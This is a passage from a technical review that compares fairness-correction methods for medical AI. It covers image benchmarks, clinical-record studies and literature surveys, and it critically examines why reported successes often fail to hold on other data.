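A comparison of correction methods is informative only if the models differ in nothing but the method, so each method needs the same images, the same training and test split, and the same tuning effort. One baseline should be ordinary training on group-balanced data, because several methods start by balancing the groups, and any gain from that step could otherwise be credited to the rest of the method. Researchers must also state how they chose the final model from those they trained. They need to test on several datasets, since a method may do well on one by chance.

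In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that the optimiser (the rule that updates a network's parameters), its learning rate and the pretrained starting weights all affected both accuracy and disparities. The better optimiser differed between datasets. A comparison that uses the same setting for every method may therefore favour the methods that happen to suit it.

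### Nine methods on chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues used all the images in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained separate classifiers for "No Finding", pneumothorax and fracture, and defined groups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary ERM with nine alternatives. They also audited the "No Finding" labels.

| Aim | Methods |
|---|---|
| Simple baselines | Balanced ERM, which repeats cases from smaller groups; a separate model for each group |
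| Equalised odds | Adversarial training; penalties on the MMD or on mean scores; FairALM, which treats fairness as a constraint |
| Better worst-group performance | GroupDRO; ARL and JTT, which give more weight to hard cases and need no group labels |

They kept a sixth of the images for testing and divided the rest into five parts. For each setting they trained five models, using a different part for validation each time, and chose the setting with the highest average worst-group AUROC.

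No method significantly outperformed balanced ERM on any measure. The main results are for "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR, which the researchers describe as representative of the other tasks. GroupDRO did not significantly change results for the worst group, while ARL and JTT seemed to produce worse and less calibrated models. Balanced ERM sometimes beat ordinary ERM and separate models, especially on AUROC.

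The selection rule also made the methods that aim for equalised odds appear to do little about the gaps. A strong penalty lowers AUROC, so choosing by worst-group AUROC always favours a weak one. The researchers therefore varied the penalty's strength, λ, for adversarial training and the two penalties on scores, with ethnicity as the attribute. At λ = 0, all three methods are the same as balanced ERM. At high values, the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and average score shrank to zero.

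Raising λ did not improve AUROC or calibration for any group, and any rise in a group's true positive rate came with a fall in its specificity. When λ was high enough for the models to satisfy equalised odds, AUROC had dropped sharply and calibration error had risen. Pfohl and colleagues found much the same on hospital records, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) closed gaps between groups in chest X-ray models when the test images came from the same source as the training images.

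A different threshold for one group might have been enough to address the gap between Black and White patients, without a different model. At a shared threshold, ERM wrongly classified a larger share of ill Black patients as healthy than of ill White patients, but it also correctly classified a larger share of healthy Black patients. AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. The benchmark did not include post-processing, so it does not show how changing the threshold compares with the methods tested.

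### Eleven algorithms on ten datasets

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) extended the comparison to skin photographs, retinal images, CT and MRI. Their ten datasets range from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They compared ERM with ten alternatives, including resampling, GroupDRO, a separate output layer for each group and several ways of removing group information from the features. They trained over 7,000 models.

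They first examined how to choose the final model, using ERM alone. Suppose group A is four times as large as group B, and one model has an AUROC of 0.90 in A and 0.80 in B, while another has 0.88 and 0.83. Selection by overall performance will probably favour the first model, because A is larger. "Minimax Pareto" selection favours the second. It discards every model for which another has a higher AUROC in at least one group and a lower AUROC in none, then picks the remaining model with the best worst-group AUROC.

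Pareto selection ranked about 1.5 on average among three selection rules for worst-group AUROC, while selection by overall performance ranked about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, and overall AUROC did not fall significantly. A developer can therefore help the worst-served group without any special training method if the validation data include group labels. Idrissi and colleagues found the same on non-medical benchmarks.

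Zong and colleagues then applied Pareto selection to all eleven algorithms. None significantly beat ERM on worst-group AUROC, overall AUROC or the gap between groups, on data from either the same source or a new one. Some that ranked above ERM on the original source ranked below it on the new one.

SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUROC in both settings, though its lead over ERM was not significant. It averages the parameters from many training steps instead of using those from a single step. The average tends to lie in a flat region of the loss, where small parameter changes have little effect, and models in such regions often perform better on unfamiliar data. SWAD needs no group labels and is not designed to narrow gaps between groups. It sometimes widened them while improving performance for every group.

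### Whether the rank tests could detect a modest benefit

"No significant difference" is weak evidence if the test would have missed a useful improvement. MEDFAIR's test ranks the algorithms on each combination of dataset and attribute and then averages the ranks. Two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where k is the number of algorithms, N is the number of combinations and q is a constant that depends on k. The ten datasets and their attributes give 20 combinations. With k = 11, q is 3.22, so an algorithm has to finish about 3.4 places above ERM on average.

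A required difference of 3.4 in average rank is hard to reach. An algorithm that ranked exactly one place above ERM in all 20 combinations would differ from it by only 1.0, yet 20 wins out of 20 would happen by chance only about once in a million times if the combinations were independent. For the three selection rules, the required difference is only about 0.74, which helps to explain why that result was significant and the comparison of algorithms was not.

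The test weights every combination equally, so 110 brain scans influence the result as much as 370,955 X-rays, even though the ranking of eleven algorithms on so few scans must be mostly noise. The analyses by age and by sex also use the same images, so the 20 combinations contain less information than 20 separate datasets would.

MEDFAIR makes it unlikely that any of these algorithms is much better than ERM in almost all settings. An algorithm could still have a small, consistent benefit, or a large benefit on datasets with the particular problem it addresses. Zong and colleagues favour the second possibility. For example, resampling addresses unequal group sizes, but it may fail when the dataset also has faulty labels.

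### Retinal photographs: training methods and thresholds in one study

Neither benchmark tested group-specific thresholds. Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, compared them with methods from MEDFAIR on one task, recognising high blood pressure from photographs of the back of the eye. They used 80,966 images of 78,346 volunteers, about three-quarters of whom met the study's definition of high blood pressure. The uncorrected model had an overall AUROC of 0.71 but performed very unevenly.

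| Attribute | Lowest AUROC | AUROC gap | Lowest true positive rate | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.55 | 0.15 | 64% | 33 points |
| Assessment centre | 0.64 | 0.10 | 78% | 15 points |
| Alcohol consumption | 0.67 | 0.07 | 76% | 12 points |
| Ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.03 | 73% | 11 points |
| Deprivation | 0.70 | 0.02 | 82% | 2 points |

The gap between centres was unexpected because UK Biobank uses the same type of scanner and the same procedures everywhere. The model performed worst on images from one centre, which the paper calls f. The researchers checked the volunteers' ages and sexes, the image quality, the number of images and the prevalence of high blood pressure at that centre, but none of these explained the result. The model's internal features for centre f differed from those for the other centres, but the researchers could not identify why.

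They then trained a model with each correction three times for each attribute. The table gives the worst group's result first, then the gap between the best and worst groups.

| Correction | AUROC by age | True positive rate by age | AUROC by centre | True positive rate by centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 / 0.150 | 64.3% / 32.8 | 0.642 / 0.104 | 77.5% / 14.9 |
| Resampling | 0.497 / 0.185 | 69.2% / 28.3 | 0.645 / 0.098 | 79.9% / 14.6 |
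| GroupDRO | 0.472 / 0.147 | 65.9% / 34.1 | 0.637 / 0.105 | 77.9% / 18.3 |
| Adversarial training | 0.521 / 0.107 | 64.9% / 34.9 | 0.584 / 0.089 | 78.5% / 19.7 |
| Separate output layers | 0.602 / 0.101 | 74.3% / 18.9 | 0.646 / 0.106 | 78.0% / 18.9 |
| SWAD | 0.571 / 0.130 | 65.0% / 33.9 | 0.650 / 0.095 | 77.6% / 15.6 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 0.550 / 0.150 | 76.8% / 22.0 | 0.642 / 0.104 | 75.5% / 19.0 |

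No correction worked for both attributes. Separate output layers helped most with age but slightly lowered overall performance, and they did little to reduce disparities between centres. Adversarial training narrowed the AUROC gap between centres only because the best centre's AUROC fell more (from 0.746 to 0.673) than the worst centre's (from 0.642 to 0.584). Among the age corrections, only SWAD preserved overall AUROC, and GroupDRO lowered it the most. The corrections for centre reduced overall AUROC less, with notable losses only from adversarial training and a method that separates disease features from group features.

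As in the running example, prevalence may have led GroupDRO to favour the wrong group. The model already had its lowest AUROC on volunteers over 70. High blood pressure was much less common in the youngest volunteers, so their outcomes were less predictable and their loss was probably higher than the oldest group's.

The researchers gave each group the threshold that was optimal for it, which is a different aim from equalising true positive rates. For age, these thresholds produced the highest minimum true positive rate, raising it by 12.5 percentage points, but the lowest positive predictive value in any age group fell from 72.4% to 69.9%. For centres, they made the true positive rates slightly worse.

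The age results come from few people. Volunteers over 70 supplied 2.5% of the images, or about 200 of those in the test set, and the reported error rates imply that only about 30 of these came from people without high blood pressure. An AUROC from such a small sample is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, and the reported variation between training runs does not include this uncertainty. In the paper's breakdown by age and centre, volunteers over 70 appear only at centre f, so the worst age result and the worst centre result come partly from the same people.

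### Equal tuning and data augmentation

For their NH-Fair benchmark, Tan, Hu and Zhang tuned every method separately on each of seven image datasets, which took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Two of the datasets are medical, HAM10000 (images of skin lesions) and Fitzpatrick17k (photographs of skin conditions). They first chose a strong ERM model. For each correction, they then looked for a version that improved both groups, and accepted a trade-off between groups only if they found none. The table gives overall AUROC, then AUROC in the worse-served group, averaged over five runs.

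| Method | HAM10000, groups by age | Fitzpatrick17k, groups by skin type |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.884 / 0.847 | 0.897 / 0.884 |
| RandAugment | 0.891 / 0.847 | 0.913 / 0.902 |
| Resampling | 0.878 / 0.848 | 0.908 / 0.890 |
| GroupDRO | 0.877 / 0.840 | 0.907 / 0.901 |
| LAFTR (adversarial) | 0.867 / 0.817 | 0.910 / 0.897 |
| Final-layer retraining | 0.871 / 0.825 | 0.900 / 0.886 |
| OxonFair (post-processing) | 0.885 / 0.838 | 0.896 / 0.884 |

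Resampling, GroupDRO and LAFTR all outperformed ERM on Fitzpatrick17k, but all three lowered overall AUROC on HAM10000. Across the seven datasets, most fairness methods did not significantly outperform well-tuned ERM.

The most reliable method was RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness. It applies random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the training images to make them more varied. On the test images, Tan and colleagues classed it as better than ERM for both groups in all seven datasets, although the worse-served group's gain on HAM10000 was negligible. The gap there widened from 4.1 to 5.0 points because the other group gained more, so RandAugment would count as a failure on that dataset if judged by the gap alone, even though neither group did worse.

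For some corrections, validation results predicted test results poorly. Final-layer retraining improved both groups on the validation images of all seven datasets, but on the test images of only two. The number of datasets where both groups improved also fell from three to two for resampling and from two to one for GroupDRO. A developer who reports validation results for the model they selected is therefore likely to overstate the benefit.

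On HAM10000, OxonFair scored over 99 out of 100 for both equalised odds and demographic parity. When prevalence differs between groups, only a model that does little better than guessing can score so high on both. If skin cancer was more common in the older group, as is likely, the classifier was nearly useless at its chosen cut-off, although its AUROC does not show this.

Success on the bird pictures that Sagawa, Idrissi and their colleagues used is weak evidence that a method will help patients. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on those pictures, but such gains were harder to achieve for demographic groups. Tan and colleagues suspect that a shortcut such as the background of a photograph is easier to correct than the subtler differences between groups of people.

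### Foundation models

Foundation models are large networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 of them on 17 medical image datasets and found disparities throughout. On a given dataset, different models tended to do better on the same sex, such as women on MIMIC-CXR. This suggests that the data matter more than the choice of model.

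The team tested three corrections with two ways of adapting a model. Linear probing leaves the network unchanged and trains only a new output layer. LoRA also trains small additions to the network's existing layers. The table gives AUROC averaged over MIMIC-CXR, HAM10000 and FairVLMed10k, a set of eye images.

| Adaptation and correction | Women | Men | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.5 |
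| Linear probing + resampling | 0.760 | 0.755 | 0.6 |
| Linear probing + GroupDRO | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.5 |
| Linear probing + adversarial training | 0.762 | 0.757 | 0.5 |
| LoRA | 0.833 | 0.813 | 2.0 |
| LoRA + resampling | 0.843 | 0.825 | 1.9 |
| LoRA + GroupDRO | 0.800 | 0.787 | 1.2 |
| LoRA + adversarial training | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.6 |

When the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, both GroupDRO and adversarial training narrowed the gap between the sexes by making the model worse for each. Resampling improved AUROC for both sexes by about a point, but raised the difference in calibration error between them from 0.35 to 1.01 percentage points. With linear probing, the corrections hardly changed anything.

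The small gaps for linear probing are partly misleading because each gap in the table is the difference between two averages. The models favoured women on MIMIC-CXR but men on FairVLMed10k, and these opposite gaps cancel out when averaged. A correction could therefore reduce both and barely change the gap in the table.

Other studies of foundation models suggest that the effect of an adjustment depends on the model. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) reports that retraining on a balanced set of chest X-rays made one model, GLoRIA, fairer and the others less fair. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites a comparison on pneumonia in which LoRA produced less bias than linear probing, the reverse of the order in the table above.

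A more recent audit, *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), includes classifiers based on quantum computing. It accepts a correction only if it reduces disparity and keeps overall AUROC close to the uncorrected model's. Ranking by disparity alone would have favoured the versions this rule rejects. On CheXpert, several models were close to chance for the youngest patients, and no correction made them good enough to use. The rule does not check each subgroup's AUROC after correction, so a correction that harms a small group could still pass.

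### Papers that propose a new method

Papers that introduce a method usually report better results for it than neutral benchmarks do. Researchers know their own method best, tune it most carefully and are more likely to publish if it outperforms the alternatives. Retraining the final layer is a useful example because neutral researchers have since tested it.

Last-layer retraining comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). A network given standard training often learns both the real signs of a class and the shortcuts, and its final layer determines how much each one counts. The developer therefore trains the network on all the data, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer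 Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts. In NH-Fair, the method lowered AUROC for both age groups on HAM10000 and made almost no difference on Fitzpatrick17k.

*From Detection to Mitigation* reports better results with a different final layer. The researchers replaced the last layer of a chest X-ray network with XGBoost, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The study covers four conditions, while the team's earlier version covered only pleural effusion. The new layer has about 20,000 parameters to train, compared with about 8 million in the whole network. On CheXpert, it reduced disparities about as much as, or more than, reweighting, adversarial training and other full retraining methods. The largest reductions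 came from combining it with active learning, which repeatedly adds the cases the model is least sure about to the training set.

For pleural effusion in women, the gap in miss rates between racial groups fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points, mostly because fewer cases were missed in the groups with the highest miss rates. The miss rate fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for White women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women.

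The paper's main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is harder to interpret because it depends on prevalence. In CheXpert, 18.3% of the images of Black patients and 11.5% of those of White patients show an enlarged heart. A model that guessed at random would score about 0.18 for Black patients and 0.12 for White patients, so the measure can differ between groups even when the model ranks patients equally well in both. A change in the gap between groups may therefore be weak evidence about fairness.

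Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Distillation*, trained a "teacher" model for each group, then a single "student" model that learns from each patient's group teacher. They report higher AUROC and smaller gaps between groups than ERM, GroupDRO and SWAD on datasets from MEDFAIR. They also trained their models with CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another. Unless the competing methods also used CutMix, some of the gain may come from augmentation, which was enough to beat most fairness methods in NH-Fair.

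Penalties on scores can miss differences in how a model treats groups. For example, if one feature raises group A's scores by 0.3 and another lowers them by 0.3, the average score does not change. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on differences in each feature's contribution. Across 960 models for skin cancer and glaucoma, the best models with the added penalty had equalised odds gaps 9% to 39% smaller than those of the best models with only a score penalty, and balanced accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points.

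However, the researchers chose these versions by their results on the test data. They also tried five strengths of each score penalty alone, but 25 combinations of each score penalty with the new one. The best of 25 models will usually beat the best of five, even if the new penalty has no effect. A fair test would try the same number of versions of each method and choose the best of each on validation data.

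Some papers report less favourable results for their own methods. In *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022), further training of a finished network reduced the difference between subgroups in the share flagged from 42 percentage points to 2 on synthetic data with a strong built-in bias, but balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 59%, not far above chance. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies on 15 chest X-ray findings and reports no significant difference among them in how much AUROC varied between subgroups. For the worst-served subgroup, the new method performed about as well as ordinary training and balanced sampling.

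## Comparisons on clinical records and surveys of the literature

The image benchmarks included few post-processing methods. Studies of clinical records more often compare corrections from several stages on the same patients. On such records, Pfohl and colleagues found little benefit from alternative training objectives, and Dang and colleagues found that the results of post-processing depended heavily on the dataset. Other comparisons and surveys of the literature report much more success.

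### Depression after childbirth

In an early study, *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, Park, Hu and colleagues (2021) started from Medicaid claims for 573,634 women and girls aged 12 to 55 who gave birth between 2014 and 2018. About 55% were White and 38% were Black. The team trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted decision trees to predict both a recorded diagnosis of postpartum depression and the use of mental health services after the birth. To reduce bias, they tried reweighing, leaving race out of the model, and Prejudice Remover, a training penalty that discourages predictions from depending on race.

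The study measured disparate impact, here the share of Black women flagged divided by the share of White women flagged, and the difference in true positive rates. The uncorrected logistic regression for depression flagged Black women 0.31 times as often as White women, and its true positive rate was 19 percentage points lower for Black women. Leaving race out changed the ratio to 0.61 and the gap to 5 points. With reweighing, the ratio was 0.79 and the true positive rate was 2 points higher for Black women.

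Whether this is an improvement depends on the diagnoses. After adjustment for other risk factors, White women had about twice the odds of a recorded diagnosis of postpartum depression. Baxter notes in *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare* that other research more often finds higher rates among minority women. Park's team took this discrepancy as a sign that doctors screen Black women less promptly and miss more of their symptoms. If they are right, reweighing is appropriate, because it makes a diagnosis appear equally common in both groups.

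Among women with similarly high predicted risk, Black women were in worse health, which suggests that the models underestimated their needs. This result supports the team's interpretation without relying on the diagnoses. The near-equal true positive rates are weaker evidence because they cover only women with a recorded diagnosis, so a Black woman whose depression nobody recorded does not count as missed.

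An earlier paper by Dang's team, *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (2022), reports similar success in four study populations. Reweighing, PSTA (the threshold adjustment that the team later recommended) and a method that makes the features' distributions more alike across groups all substantially improved fairness without lowering accuracy.

### Three corrections and four models in opioid treatment

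*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) compared one correction from each stage, using 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction from a national US database. The models used 25 facts recorded at admission to predict whether a patient would drop out early, which happened in 54% of episodes, and whether treatment would last more than 180 days, which happened in 39%. A clinic could use the predictions to decide who gets extra reminders, counselling or follow-up.

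Before training, the team applied reweighing. During training, they used exponentiated gradient reduction, which limits the gap in error rates between groups. This method trains a classifier, measures the gap, reweights the training cases to reduce it, and trains again. The final model uses one of the resulting classifiers at random for each prediction, so the same patient can get different predictions. After training, the team set a separate threshold for each group. The table gives the difference between Black and White patients' false positive rates for early dropout, in percentage points.

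| Model | Uncorrected | Reweighing | Constrained training | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Boosted decision trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

The uncorrected gaps are very large compared with the difference in actual early dropout rates, which were 60% of episodes for Black patients and 53% for White patients. The models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69. Weak models tend to give most patients middling scores, so a modest difference in scores between groups can put many more patients from one group above a shared threshold. Leaving out race, ethnicity and age barely changed overall performance and did not remove the gaps.

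The study also reports the ratio of the lower false positive rate to the higher one, so the approximate rates can be calculated from the ratio and the gap. Among patients who did not drop out, the boosted trees originally flagged about 57% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. With group-specific thresholds, they flagged 37% to 38% of both groups. This reduced false alarms among Black patients but increased them among White patients, who accounted for 84% of the episodes, so total false alarms rose.

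The correction also affected the patients who did drop out. The uncorrected trees identified about 79% of dropouts among Black patients and 56% among White patients. After correction, the two rates were nearly equal. A model this weak could not have reached 79% in both groups at the new false positive rate, so the thresholds must have lowered the true positive rate for Black patients. If a flag leads to extra support, some Black patients who needed that support would no longer receive it. Whether the correction helps them depends on how the harm of an unnecessary intervention compares with that of a missed dropout.

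In some comparisons, the gap narrowed but the false positive rate rose in both groups. Wang and colleagues found such trade-offs with all three corrections. They also found that threshold adjustment often worsened both true and false positive rates for every group compared.

Thresholds also worked poorly for the neural network on the other outcome, long treatment. After correction, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients was 14.9 points, slightly more than before, and the gap between age groups was 37.2 points. The researchers suggest that the network's scores lay close to 0 or 1, so moving a threshold would change few predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hardt and colleagues showed that randomly reversing some predictions can equalise error rates even when a model gives only yes-or-no answers. The thresholds may also have suited the validation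 patients better than the test patients.

The age results for early dropout are hard to interpret. After reweighing, the reported gap in false positive rates grew from 5.3 to 7.5 points for the boosted trees and from 4.4 to 7.4 for the neural network, although the paper's text describes a reduction. The ratio of the lowest to the highest rate improved for both models. The gap compares two age groups and the ratio covers three, which may explain part of the conflict.

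### Combining corrections from several stages

Combining corrections seems reasonable if a disparity has several causes. *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare* (Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) tested single and combined corrections on three tasks, and a different method stood out in each.

| Task | Method | Reported improvement in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Adversarial debiasing | 95%, with no loss of accuracy |
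| Stroke prediction | Reweighing | 41% |
| Alzheimer's disease detection | Reject option classification | Nearly 50% |

Combining stages did not consistently improve the results, and fairness gains often came with lower accuracy. The percentages are relative, so their importance depends on the size of the original disparity. A 95% reduction closes 19 points of a 20-point gap but only 1.9 points of a 2-point gap. A different method did best in each task, which could mean that the datasets had different problems but could also be partly chance, since some method always comes first. *FairHealthGrid* (Paiva, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025), a related study on three healthcare datasets, also found that results varied widely and that no method was best everywhere.

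Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, report how often corrections failed. They first created sets of artificial patient records, each with a bias that one method should correct. On these records, single corrections reduced the equalised odds gap by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and combinations reduced it by 3.3 points.

They then applied the same methods to real records of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to predict stroke within two years. They used seven types of model and measured gaps across combinations of race and sex.

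| | Single corrections | Combined corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalised odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Average change in AUROC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

Most corrections failed to narrow the gap, and the average gap widened. The test was demanding because the test patients came from other states and later years and had strokes about twice as often as the development patients. Some of the gaps also look unreliable. The uncorrected decision tree had a gap of 100 points, which means the rate was 0% in one subgroup and 100% in another. Such extreme values can dominate an average, so the share of runs that narrowed the gap is probably the better guide.

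Some combinations did well. Reweighing followed by an ensemble trained on group-balanced samples reduced a random forest's gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points and lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. A paper that reported only this combination would seem to provide strong evidence for using several corrections together.

### A gain that a second dataset did not reproduce

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, designed a sequence of corrections for several kinds of bias but tested only part of it in their final analysis. They compared two random forests for predicting readmission within 30 days. One was an ordinary model, and the other also used indicators for missing values and gave more weight to patients from under-represented racial groups. The main dataset covered 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, and the second contained synthetic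 Medicare claims. The table gives the ordinary model's result first, then the corrected model's.

| Measure | Diabetes records | Synthetic claims |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 / 0.640 | 0.798 / 0.796 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.231 / 0.213 | 0.187 / 0.183 |
| Gap in share flagged | 20.6 / 12.4 points | 69.3 / 73.0 points |
| Lowest true positive rate divided by highest | 0.44 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.63 |

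The study calls the last measure the equalised odds ratio, but this measure ignores false positives and so measures equal opportunity. On the diabetes records, the corrected model moved closer to demographic parity but further from equal opportunity, although the confidence intervals for the true positive ratio were wide and overlapped.

One possible reason is that the corrected model flagged fewer people in every group. Suppose a model flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, and a correction lowers these shares to 20% and 8%. The gap narrows from 20 to 12 points even though the second group's share falls from half of the first group's to two-fifths.

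The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if illness or readmission occurred and 0 if not. About 11.2% of the diabetes test cases ended in readmission, so predicting 11.2% for everyone would score 0.112 × 0.888, or about 0.099. Both models' scores were more than twice as high, and higher is worse. Both were trained with extra weight on readmissions, which van den Goorbergh and colleagues found inflates predicted risks. The correction improved the Brier score but left the predictions unsuitable as estimates of risk.

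The gain in demographic parity did not appear in the synthetic claims data. This is weak evidence about real hospitals, because synthetic records may not preserve the relationships between patient groups and outcomes. The researchers also trained a separate model on the claims data, so the comparison tests whether the method works on other data rather than whether the diabetes model transfers.

An earlier version of the manuscript claimed that the corrections improved both discrimination and fairness. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An could not reproduce this when they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data, so they withdrew the claim, along with a reported 22.4% reduction in bias from one of the stages.

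### What the surveys counted

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies, mostly of racial and ethnic bias, from a search that ended in November 2022. Thirty studies reported that their correction reduced bias, three that it was ineffective, and two that it had no effect. That is a success rate of 86% (85% in the abstract). The review classified every pre-processing and in-processing correction as effective.

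The review counted a correction as "effective" if the original researchers said it was. The studies had no common definition of success, and none reported asking patients, clinicians or others affected how large a reduction in disparity would matter in practice. All of them tested corrections on past records rather than in live care. The review's figure is therefore the share of studies that reported success, not the probability that a correction will work in a hospital.

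*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covered far more of the literature, with a search up to September 2024. It included 467 papers, of which 267 reported attempts to reduce bias.

| Stage | Papers | Share of the 267 |
|---|---|---|
| In-processing | 176 | 65.9% |
| Pre-processing | 96 | 36.0% |
| Post-processing | 31 | 11.6% |

The shares total more than 100% because 30 papers used methods from more than one stage. Of these, 19 compared existing methods and 11 developed new methods that span several stages. Direct comparisons between stages are therefore rare. Post-processing has received the least attention, although it is often the only option for a hospital that buys a finished model.

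This review shows how limited the evidence is, though it did not calculate a success rate. All 467 papers used past data, and 66% used only public datasets. Of the 435 that measured fairness between groups, only 14 considered calibration. An earlier survey, *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), also found too little critical evaluation of whether corrections work.

### Why surveys report success and benchmarks find little benefit

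The best-supported explanation is the choice of measure. Studies often count a correction as successful if it narrows a gap, while MEDFAIR and similar benchmarks also measure whether the worst-served group's AUROC improves. A correction can narrow the gap without improving that group's AUROC. Zhang and colleagues used strong penalties to close gaps in error rates on chest X-rays, but AUROC fell and calibration worsened. The diabetes study shows that even two measures of fairness can give conflicting results for the same model.

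In their review, Gadhoumi and colleagues class Foryciarz's study of statin guidelines as a success. Recalibration in that study improved agreement with the guideline at some thresholds but widened the differences in error rates between groups, so the study would count as a failure under equalised odds.

The conflict is also partly due to differences in what the studies tested. In that review, 60% of the studies changed the model's design, for example by adding or removing race as an input or by predicting a different outcome, and benchmarks rarely include such changes. This cannot explain the whole conflict, however, because all the resampling, penalty and adversarial methods in the review also counted as effective.

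There is good evidence that results from one dataset may not hold on another. Different methods performed best on the breast cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's tasks, and the methods in *FairSelect* worked much better on artificial records designed to suit them than on real ones. Liu and colleagues found that 226 of the 241 public datasets in their review appeared in fewer than five papers, so other teams have seldom repeated a result on the same data. Nobody has measured how much the reported success rate would fall if every study used several datasets.

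Weak baselines probably matter too, but the evidence comes mainly from images. Tan, Hu and Zhang found that most fairness methods lost their advantage over ordinary training once it was well tuned. Zong and colleagues add that studies of corrections often use different or unclear rules for choosing the final model, which makes comparisons inconsistent even on the same dataset. No comparable check exists for the 35 studies in the review, so it is conjecture that weak baselines inflated their results.

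Researchers may publish successes more readily than failures. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect this but did not test it. Comparisons that report all their results find more failures. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), which covers general datasets, found that existing methods worsened both fairness and performance in 25% of scenarios on average. Reweighing did best, achieving a good trade-off between the two or improving both in 77% of scenarios. The methods did worse on imbalanced datasets, which are common in medicine because many diseases are rare.

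A simple calculation shows how large the effect of selective reporting could be. In *FairSelect*, a single correction narrowed the equalised odds gap in 22.3% of runs. If each attempt had that chance of success and the attempts were independent, a team that tried eight versions would have a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.223)^8 = 0.87

of finding at least one that worked. If every team did this and published only its best version, about 87% of papers would report success, close to the 86% in the review. Real attempts on the same data are not independent, and the review does not record how many versions each team tried. The calculation shows that a high published success rate is compatible with methods that usually fail, but it is not evidence that the 35 teams selected their results in this way.

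## Whether a correction holds at another hospital

Most of the comparisons so far tested a correction on patients from the same source as the training patients. A correction often does not work on the patients of a hospital that buys the model. In the heart study by Lee and colleagues, oversampling almost closed the gap between Black and White people in UK Biobank but did not help at a London hospital.

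### What can differ between two hospitals

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Four kinds matter most for subgroup corrections.

| What differs at the new hospital | What it can undo | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in all groups | Calibration, and the predictive value of a positive result | A prevalence correction, or a new shared cut-off |
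| Prevalence within one group | Calibration in that group, and equal shares flagged (the result DANN aims for) | A prevalence correction for that group |
| Image appearance, for example because of a different scanner | Group-specific thresholds and recalibration, and sometimes the ranking itself | New thresholds or recalibration if only the scores have moved; more varied or local training images if the ranking is worse |
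| Labelling practice | Any correction that relies on the recorded labels | Expert relabelling of a sample |

Synthetic images can add variety to the training set, but *FairGen* (2026) reports trade-offs between fairness measures on three outside datasets.

Suppose prevalence in group B is 10% at the old hospital and 20% at the new one. The formula that undoes reweighing also works here. It multiplies the odds by (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90), or 2.25. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.5625, a risk of 36%.

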